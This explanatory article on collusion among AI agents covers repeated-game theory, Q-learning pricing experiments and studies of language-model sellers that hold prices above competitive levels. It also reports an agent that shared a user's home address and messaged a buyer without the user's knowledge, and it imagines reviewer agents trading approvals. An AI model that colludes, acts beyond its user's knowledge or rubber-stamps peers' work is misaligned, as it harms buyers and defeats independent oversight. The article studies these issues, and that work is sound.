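# Alliances, strategies and collusion among AI agents that trade and work without human supervision

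## What collusion between AI agents means and why it can pay

An AI agent is a language model, or another learning program, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments or code. Collusion among AI agents is cooperation that benefits them and harms someone they ought to be competing with, checking or serving. Economists developed the theory of collusion for human sellers, but much of it also applies to AI agents because it depends on what each seller earns and can observe, and hardly at all on who or what sets the price. The new element is that companies and private users now let agents negotiate, set prices and work in groups while no human monitors their exchanges.

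Agents differ only slightly from chatbots in technical terms. They run on the same large language models, but in a loop, so they can keep taking steps while the user is away, as Sataua explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). Sataua describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. It is unclear whether Muse broke a rule. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and Muse may have acted on permission it already had.

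Muse was running unmonitored, meaning that no person read its messages or approved its actions as they happened. Keeping logs for people to read later does not make an agent monitored. Robb could post screenshots of the exchange only after the buyer had been to the house.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, work under closer supervision when they spend money. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment service in which the user checks the items and total for every purchase, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the company expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Businesses use agents for larger deals. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that negotiate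 supplier contracts while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

Consumers buy very little through AI agents so far. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share is roughly one dollar in two thousand. Much of the evidence about agents that trade with one another therefore comes from simulations.

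Collusion needs at least two agents, so it needs an agent economy, in which agents exchange goods, money, services or information. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates one. Assistant agents act for consumers, service agents act for competing businesses, and they can search, send messages, propose orders and pay. Bansal and colleagues point out that shopping agents at the time were mostly designed to deal with humans on the business side. Two agents in direct conversation could find offers that no website lists, because asking takes them very little effort, and two sellers' agents can talk to each other just as easily.

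### When coordination becomes collusion

Coordination means agents adjust their actions to one another's, and people who run several agents usually want it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, built themselves tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An alliance is an arrangement in which agents support one another over time, and it may also be harmless.

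Suppose some of those 45 agents had started to approve one another's weak findings in return for the same favour. The forum would have looked much the same, with agents reading and endorsing each other's work, but anyone who relied on the review would have lost the independent judgement it was supposed to supply. Coordination becomes collusion when it harms a third party to whom the agents owed competition or independent judgement. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi's survey of the field, uses a narrower definition that covers only competitors. Reviewers who trade approvals are not competitors in any ordinary sense, but "collusion" still describes what they do reasonably well.

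Cooperation between agents becomes collusion when it harms a third party, so the same two agents can cooperate harmlessly in one matter and collude in another. Two shops that share a delivery van lower their costs without hurting their customers. If they also agree to charge the same high price, their customers pay more.

Collusion is explicit when agents reach it by exchanging messages, and tacit when they sustain it only by watching and reacting to what the others do. A cartel is a group of sellers that agrees on prices, quantities or who serves which customers. A side channel is any means by which agents can exchange messages, whether or not it was meant for that purpose. Examples include a chat window and the description field of a product listing, if a rival can read it.

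The line between explicit and tacit collusion is sometimes unclear. A seller that doubles its price for one minute at four in the morning, when nobody is buying, has arguably sent its rival a message, even though it only set a price. The distinction matters a good deal in competition law because the law mostly looks for an agreement.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two agents sell identical bottles of water that cost them $1.50 each. A hundred buyers come by every day. Each wants one bottle, will pay up to $2.50 and goes to the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly.

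On a single day, if both sellers charge $2.50, each sells 50 bottles at a margin of $1 and earns $50. A seller that drops its price to $2.49 gets all 100 buyers and earns $99. The other seller has the same incentive to charge $2.48, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price is $1.50, or a cent or two above it, where neither gains by changing its own price. This is the competitive price, and it leaves almost no profit. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Here it is $2.50, since no one would buy at $2.51. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive.

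When the sellers meet again every day, each can respond if the other undercuts. Suppose each charges $2.50 until one of them undercuts the other, and $1.50 for ever after that. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The undercut is the deviation, and the price war that follows is the punishment.

Whether the rule works depends on how much the sellers care about later profits. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that the seller will earn tomorrow. It lies between 0 and 1. Keeping to the arrangement is then worth

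50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)

while undercutting brings in $99 once and nothing afterwards. The arrangement holds if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 99, which means δ ≥ 1 − 50/99 ≈ 0.495.

So a seller does better to leave the price alone if a dollar tomorrow is worth at least about fifty cents to it today. The sellers can do this without making promises or exchanging messages. The buyers pay $100 a day more than they would under competition.

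An agent needs very little patience to meet a threshold of 0.495. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today. But δ can also stand for the chance that the market opens again the next day, so doubt about that could lower it in practice. An agent whose operator may switch it off tonight has good reason to take the $99.

The threshold depends heavily on the details. Each case in the table differs from the first only in the respect named.

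| Case | Lowest δ at which the $2.50 price holds |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, punishment from the next day, endless price war | 0.495 |
| Four sellers | 0.75 |
| Ten sellers | 0.90 |
| The rival takes a week to notice the undercut | 0.90 |
| The price war lasts two days, then the price returns to $2.50 | 0.61 |
| The price war lasts one day, then the price returns to $2.50 | 0.98 |

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because each one gets a smaller share of the profit, while the gain from undercutting stays the same. Four sellers earn $25 a day each, but an undercut still brings in $99, so the condition becomes 25/(1 − δ) ≥ 99. Ghaemi likewise expects collusion to be most stable between two sellers and hard to sustain among five or more. This is a tendency rather than a hard limit, since Anthropic saw price-fixing in experiments with three to eight agents.

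Visible prices matter because a seller can punish a rival's undercut only after noticing it. If the rival needs a week to discover the undercut, the deviating seller collects $99 a day for seven days before the price war begins. A public board with everyone's prices helps buyers find the cheapest bottle, but it also helps sellers sustain collusion by letting them catch a deviation within hours.

Punishment has to hurt, and it has to be credible, meaning that the punisher must be willing to carry it out. A threat to sell at $1.50 is credible because, once the other seller charges $1.50, the punisher can't earn more at any other price. A threat to sell at $1.00 forever is not, because it would cost the punisher money every day. Even the threat of an endless price war is not fully credible, since by the second day both sellers would gain by ending it, and a seller that expects it to end quickly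 has less to fear. Among four sellers, a price war of one or two days would deter nobody, however patient they were.

The argument also fails if the sellers know which day is the last. Neither can be punished later for undercutting on that day, so both undercut. Since they will undercut on the last day regardless, neither has a reason to keep prices high the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In theory, agents in a simulation with an announced final day therefore have a reason to compete from the start.

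The bottle sellers are a special case of the folk theorem. Roughly, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. For the sellers, these outcomes include charging $2.50, charging $2.00, taking turns to serve all the buyers on alternate days, and competing at $1.50. The theorem shows that collusion can last, but not whether any given agents will arrive at it. Ghaemi argues that language-model agents are patient enough by design, because they maximise discounted future rewards. This seems doubtful, because a language model has no fixed δ, and how far ahead it plans probably depends a good deal on its instructions.

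The best explanation of why sellers would message each other is also that so many outcomes are possible. Two agents that can only watch each other's prices might need weeks of trial moves to settle on $2.50, and might never manage it, but if they can exchange messages, one sentence is enough.

### Telling collusion from high prices

Researchers need a common scale to compare markets that have different costs and different customers. The usual one is the profit gain, written Δ (capital delta):

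Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive)

Here π is the sellers' actual profit, and the other two terms are their profits at the competitive and the monopoly price. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. If both bottle sellers charge $2.00, each earns $25 out of a possible $50, and Δ is 0.5. Subtracting the competitive profit matters in markets where products differ a little and sellers make some profit even under competition. With a competitive profit of $20 and a monopoly profit of $50, an actual profit of $35 again gives 0.5. Δ can fall below zero if the sellers price too low.

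Calculating Δ requires knowing costs and demand. The experimenter chooses these in a simulation, but outsiders can only estimate them in a real market, and an error in the estimated competitive price causes an error in Δ.

A high Δ does not prove collusion, even with perfect data. Suppose two crude pricing programs try a few prices at random and stop at the first one that earns a decent profit. Both might stop at $2.50. Δ would be 1 and buyers would pay the full monopoly price, but only because both programs stopped searching before trying $2.49, which would have earned more. The threat of retaliation would play no part in keeping the price high.

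An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations by forcing one seller down to $2.49 for a day and watching the rival. If the rival cuts its own price in response, and both sellers later return to $2.50, the high price is sustained by the threat of punishment for undercutting. If the rival stays at $2.50 day after day while its customers leave, it has not learned to compete. If the cut sets off ordinary competition and the price never recovers, the earlier high price was accidental and unstable.

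The difference matters because poor learning should go away as the programs improve, whereas collusion may well get stronger. Messages are helpful evidence, but a written agreement needs checking against the prices that followed, because agents can agree on $2.50 and then undercut each other the same afternoon.

### How AI agents differ from human conspirators

People who fix prices have to find partners they trust, keep the scheme secret and worry about prison. Little of this applies to software. Rival sellers may run on copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Two such copies might both pick $2.50 without reacting to each other. They might also abandon an agreement at the same time, as Anthropic's agents did in a repeated game where each player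 is tempted to betray the others but everyone suffers if all do. Messages between agents cost almost nothing, so an agent can propose a price floor to every rival in the market before the first sale. An agent's memory is a file that its operator can extend, edit or wipe. Ghaemi lists good memory among the things that speed up tacit collusion. An agent with no record of a rival's undercutting cannot punish it. An agent's goal comes from a prompt, and adding one sentence about the law, or about how long the business has to survive, could change how the agent treats its rivals and customers. Agents also enter a market with "no reputation to lose", as Anthropic puts it, which removes one reason to treat buyers fairly and one reason to keep a promise to a fellow conspirator.

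## Pricing agents that cannot talk to one another

The best-known evidence that programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages predates language-model agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to cooperate, but they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own.

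Computer scientists had seen high prices in such simulations before. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak reported programs that held back output, which raises prices. The effect was larger when the programs had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that some of these programs had merely learned badly. They therefore examined both the prices programs charged and how they responded to a price cut.

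### A market where customers do not all leave at once

Most later experiments copy the market that Calvano and colleagues used. It resembles the two bottle sellers, except that the products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some customers and keeps others. Economists call this logit demand. Out of 100 potential customers, seller 1 serves

q₁ = 100 × e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

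Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and a is the quality of the products, usually 2. The parameter μ (mu), usually 0.25, measures how attached customers are to a particular product. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller $1.

If both sellers charge $1.70, then (2 − 1.70)/0.25 is 1.2, and e^1.2 is about 3.32. Each seller serves 100 × 3.32/(3.32 + 3.32 + 1), or about 43.5 customers, and earns about $30.42 at a margin of 70 cents. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

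| Price both sellers charge | Customers each | Profit each | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | $22.29 | 0 |
| $1.60 | 45.4 | $27.25 | 0.43 |
| $1.70 | 43.5 | $30.42 | 0.71 |
| $1.80 | 40.8 | $32.66 | 0.90 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | $33.75 | 1 |
| $2.10 | 28.6 | $31.50 | 0.80 |

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives the two benchmark prices. If s is the share of customers that each seller serves, the competitive price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s) and the monopoly price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s). The equations differ only in the 2, which appears because a monopolist who owns both products still makes a sale when a customer switches from one to the other, and so can charge a higher price.

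At $1.70 the price is halfway between the two benchmarks, but Δ is (30.42 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or 0.71. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and is almost flat near the monopoly price. Sellers can therefore gain most of the extra profit from collusion without reaching the monopoly price, and Δ is usually lower when calculated from prices than from profits.

Undercutting is also less tempting here than in the bottle market. If both sellers charge $1.925, the best one-round cut is to about $1.66, which earns $41.17 instead of $33.75. If the punishment for a cut is an endless price war, the high price holds when δ is at least (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29), or about 0.39, compared with 0.495 for the bottle sellers.

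### Learning by trial and error

The programs of Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method from computer science. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last round and a column for every price that the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices between $1.43 and $1.97, the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging the column's price after the row's pair of prices.

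In every round the program finds the row for last round's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one. It then observes its profit and its rival's price, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the cell held 580, the round brought in 30 and the best estimate in the next row is 600, the new value is 0.85 × 580 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 600), or 583. The program often chooses at random at first, but the rate gradually falls towards zero. In the main experiment, it picked at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million.

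Because the rows include the rival's last price, a program can learn to respond to a price cut without being told to. Across the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the test for collusion described earlier. Where both programs had settled at $1.78, the rival dropped its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

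The programs also behaved roughly as theory predicts when the conditions for collusion got worse. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16. Without memory, prices were close to competitive. Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, a smaller decline than economists usually find among human subjects.

Researchers now dispute whether the price cuts are punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But when they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival also cut its own in 960 pairs. In nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same resting point from every possible starting combination, so their return after an undercut is weak evidence of a specific response to undercutting. They also calculated the best possible deviation against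 each trained program, over as many rounds as it took, and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average, though the programs had never tried it.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Calvano and colleagues that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by changing its strategy, though the two teams trained their programs on somewhat different schedules. Calvano and colleagues also argued against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the cut price, which should not happen in a system that just drifts back to rest. That argument is somewhat weaker if a price rise sets off the same fall. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains high prices without threats, arguing that the programs stay locked at whatever prices they have reached when experimentation ends. The high prices are well established, but it is uncertain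 whether threats sustain them, and therefore whether they result from collusion or unfinished learning.

The practical objection was that the programs learned too slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if a seller changed its price every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but Calvano and colleagues found that most of the coordination vanished when they paired trained programs with new partners, and returned only after further play. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, also found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

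### Language models as sellers

Language models remove the training problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market with language models. They first tested five models as lone sellers, reasoning that they couldn't learn much about competition from a model that can't price without a competitor. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. The other four never did, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue the task in two of its three runs.

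In each round, an agent receives a prompt that states its goal, the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also includes a history of the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and its competitor's price. Two text files follow, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent wrote in the previous round. The agent replies with its thoughts, new versions of both files and a price. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the history and the files are the agent's only record of earlier rounds. When the researchers erased both files after every round in a market with one seller, only 6 of 12 runs reached the monopoly price, compared with all 12 when the files were kept.

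The agents did not know the demand formula. Their prompt did not mention retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also an AI. It also did not include the number of rounds, so the argument that sellers compete because they foresee the last round did not apply. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Prices can converge quickly. In one sample history, from a run with slightly different instructions, one agent charged $1.50 in the first round and the other charged $3.75. Both charged $1.85 in round 8 and $1.80 in round 9, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.9. An agent's notes do not always match its prices. At that point the first agent's notes recommended staying 25 to 50 cents below the competitor, but each agent had gone only 5 cents below the other's last price.

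The main experiment had 42 runs of 300 rounds each, with GPT-4 on both sides. The researchers split the runs evenly between two versions of the instructions and varied the currency scale, since a model might treat $17 differently from $1.70. They measured prices and profits over the last 50 rounds and converted them back to a common scale. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. The agents reached those prices within a few hundred rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learning.

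### Two wordings, two price levels

Both prompts made maximising the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority and encouraged it to explore different strategies. The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt (P2) suggested risky or aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

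With the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit $28.62, so Δ was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily have written either prompt without thinking about competitors.

The undercutting prompt includes the fact that lower prices sell more, and the profit prompt does not. But when Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more, both kinds answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials. The wording therefore seems to have changed what the agents focused on rather than given them new information. When one agent with each prompt competed in the same market, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival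 and earned less, but it charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

The researchers also tried to make the agents impatient by rewriting the undercutting prompt to describe earlier profit as always preferable to later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, as a lower δ did for the Q-learning programs. The average price in 12 runs was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without the change. The instruction was mild and included no discount rate, so a rational seller might have stayed patient enough to collude. Still, the result supports the doubt raised earlier about treating a language model as if it had a fixed δ.

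Prompt wording also mattered in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's value, leaving no profit. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the value per round, so the winning bid averaged about 77% of the value. When it stressed that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%. There were only 12 runs with each wording, but the gap is large.

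The presentation of market data, as well as the instructions an agent receives, can shift prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a rival changed only how the data was presented, not the numbers, and pricing still moved. A regulator would find it hard to draw up a list of forbidden phrases. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and the answer was no.

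### Price cuts and the talk of price wars

To test whether the agents punished undercutting, Fish and colleagues estimated how much each price in rounds 101 to 300 depended on the agent's own previous price and on its rival's. The agents had chosen all these prices themselves, whereas Calvano and colleagues had forced a price cut.

With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent less if its rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round. About half of any change in the agent's own price carried over into the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response to the rival was a fifth of a cent, and less of it persisted. Moving in the same direction as the rival's price fits a scheme of rewards and punishments, and the response was stronger where prices were higher.

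But the response is small. If both sellers charge $1.70 and one cuts to $1.57 for a single round, it earns an extra $1.72. If it then returns immediately to $1.70 and the rival reacts as estimated for the profit prompt, the rival's lower prices cost the first seller about $1.37 over the following rounds. For the undercutting prompt, the loss is about 21 cents. On these figures the cut would pay in both cases, though only just with the profit prompt. The agents may well respond more sharply to a large, sudden cut than to the small, routine price changes that mostly determine these estimates. The estimated response could also be positive without any retaliation if the two agents drifted towards similar prices independently. Forcing one agent to cut its price and observing the rival's reaction would have given much clearer evidence.

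The agents' written plans also provide a kind of evidence that economists rarely get from human sellers. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". A program that compares sentences by meaning classified 221 of them as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt. One of them reads, "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war".

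To test whether an agent's written plans affect its prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, emptied its insights file and let it choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents, in a market where the monopoly price is about 92 cents above cost. The rise was 5.8 cents for agents with the undercutting prompt and 2.0 cents for those with the profit prompt, perhaps because the profit prompt already inclined them to avoid price wars. Planting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents.

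Emptying the insights file at the same time makes the comparison slightly harder to interpret. It can't explain the whole result, because the researchers also emptied the file when they planted undercutting sentences, and prices then moved the other way. The experiment shows that the content of the notes affects prices. It is weaker evidence that worries about price wars explain the high prices in the original runs, where fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned them. In the runs with the impatient prompt, plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as with the ordinary undercutting prompt, yet prices were the same. Fish and colleagues suggest that the mention of later profit made the agents think more about the future, which cancelled out the call for impatience. This may be right, but it is a guess.

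### Old models in a small market

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its behaviour may not be representative of the agents that companies use now. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. In 21 runs with the profit prompt, the average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, a Δ of 0.43. The median profit was higher, at $29.19, a Δ of 0.60.

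If both sellers had charged a steady $1.79, each would have earned about $32.50. The averages don't match that, so in some runs prices must have been too high, unequal or unstable. The stronger model still kept prices well above the competitive level, but there is no sign that it colluded better than GPT-4, whose profits with the same prompt were close to the monopoly level.

Garra repeated the comparison of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model, again with 21 runs for each prompt. The profit prompt again led to higher prices and profits, but at a lower level than in the original comparison. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. In the seven runs per prompt that used the original currency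 scale, the average price was $1.73 with the profit prompt and $1.40 with the undercutting prompt.

Garra's results also complicate the idea that punishment keeps prices high. Most of the sentences about avoiding price wars again came from agents with the profit prompt. However, agents with the undercutting prompt responded more strongly to their rival's last price, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues had found. If retaliation kept prices high, the strongest responses should appear where prices are highest, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 they did not.

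In follow-up work, Fish and co-authors found that models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series also tended to charge supracompetitive prices, to varying degrees. Neves and Bussmann simulated another pair of language-model sellers and saw them hold prices above the competitive level without instructions to do so, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*. The finding is therefore not limited to one old model, though how high prices go clearly depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

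The simplicity of the market is a more serious limitation. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and when they gave one seller a better product. But there were always exactly two sellers, costs never changed and no other seller could enter, all of which favour collusion. When Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, a competitor that came and went at random reduced collusion more than any other variation they tried, bringing Δ below 0.6. Language models may not react the same way, but this is the variation most worth repeating with them.

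In nearly all of these runs, both sellers also used the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes theoretically how a shared model can make collusion between two sellers easier, using one parameter to represent the model's built-in bias. Sellers that use different models might find collusion harder, and the mixed-model experiments in the next section provide some evidence on this.

There is still little evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite press reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research by Adams and co-authors, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Either collusion or better estimates of what each customer will pay would produce that pattern in markups.

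## Whether the high prices survive different rivals and further training

Two copies of one model may keep prices high simply because they reason alike. But competing companies may buy their pricing agents from different suppliers, give them different goals and data, and keep adjusting them. If high prices vanish under those conditions, they are much less of a concern than experiments with pairs of identical agents suggest.

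### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four small commercial models, the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The demand formula was the same as in the two-seller experiments. The two extra sellers lowered the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.33 and raised the monopoly price from about $1.93 to $2.05.

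In theory, collusion is harder in this market. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns $20.11 a round if all four charge the monopoly price and $8.15 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the others for one round can earn at most $35.51, by charging about $1.60. If the others respond with an endless price war, the sellers can sustain the monopoly price only when δ is at least (35.51 − 20.11)/(35.51 − 8.15), or 0.56, compared with 0.39 for two sellers.

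The agents received a shortened version of the profit prompt, the last 20 rounds of prices and their own brief notes. They could not exchange messages. Each of the eleven line-ups played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Δ | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
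| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | $2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | $1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
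| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

When all the sellers ran on the same model, Claude and Gemini agents captured most of the extra profit from collusion, while DeepSeek agents captured about a quarter. The Δ for GPT was negative because prices in 14 of its 20 runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that most customers bought nothing, not because the agents competed. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, and in four runs the price stayed there, which was also too high and left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a real cartel would have cut the price to earn more.

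Models also differ greatly in markets with two sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds, while most open-source models tended to charge less.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini and Claude agents cut their high opening prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so market prices stayed roughly at that level. Gemini agents had the highest prices both at the start and when they stopped cutting. DeepSeek agents went on adjusting their prices, and GPT agents never stopped. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT agents, compared with 102 of the other 120.

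The market with one agent of each model came closest to the competitive price, although 3 of its 20 runs ended near monopoly profit. The effects of particular mixtures are uncertain, because none of the seven remained significant on Lee's main statistical test after correction for the number of comparisons.

When two Gemini agents competed with two DeepSeek agents, Gemini kept the price up, but DeepSeek gained more from it. Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. By charging six cents less, each DeepSeek seller made about $19 a round, while each Gemini seller made about $15. Economists call this price leadership, in which the leader holds a high price and its rivals sell more by staying just below it.

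After round 30, the Gemini agents lowered their price in the round following a new undercut only 22% of the time, and the Claude agents only 18%. Sellers that respond this rarely seem unlikely to deter undercutting. However, many of these undercuts may have been only a cent or two, and Lee did not force any seller to make a large one.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Sellers that use the same model can still differ in other ways, which Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. When the prompts made both agents patient, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the agents settled at $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. When both prompts gave a δ of 0, the price was competitive. Stating a discount factor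 therefore had a large effect, whereas the mild call for impatience in Fish and colleagues' experiment had none.

When one agent was patient and the other impatient, their prices settled at an average of $1.62. This is below $1.80 but above $1.47, the price theory predicts because an agent with a δ of 0 has no reason to keep to any arrangement. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. The impatient agent would have earned the most by charging about $1.55 in reply, but its mistake reduced its profit by only about 1%. Such small errors can keep prices up without any threat of punishment.

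Unequal data lowered the price further, to $1.58. One agent could see its rival's past prices, and the other saw only its own results. The theory behind this test adds one term to the earlier condition for collusion. Let ρ (rho) be the chance that the rival notices an undercut. With D for the profit from undercutting, C for the profit from collusion and N for the competitive profit, collusion holds if

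δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the two-seller market, a seller earns $41.17 per period when it undercuts its rival (D), $33.75 when both keep prices high (C) and $22.29 when they compete (N). If the rival always notices a price cut, keeping prices high is worthwhile only when the seller values a dollar of next period's profit at 39 cents or more today, a threshold of 0.39. The threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the time and to 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. In a typical run, the agent without price data stayed at $1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at $1.55.

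A difference in size between the two agents hardly affected the price. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one of them, the price was $1.78, though it took more than twice as many rounds to settle. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices never settled. The lower of the two final prices averaged $1.51 against a program that had stopped learning and $1.58 against one that was still learning.

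Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their percentages make the effect look larger than it is. They compare every market with the two-seller competitive price, and find prices 36% above it with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, and the monopoly price rises, so the next table uses the benchmarks that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

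| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.47 | $1.93 | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| Three | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 0.26 |

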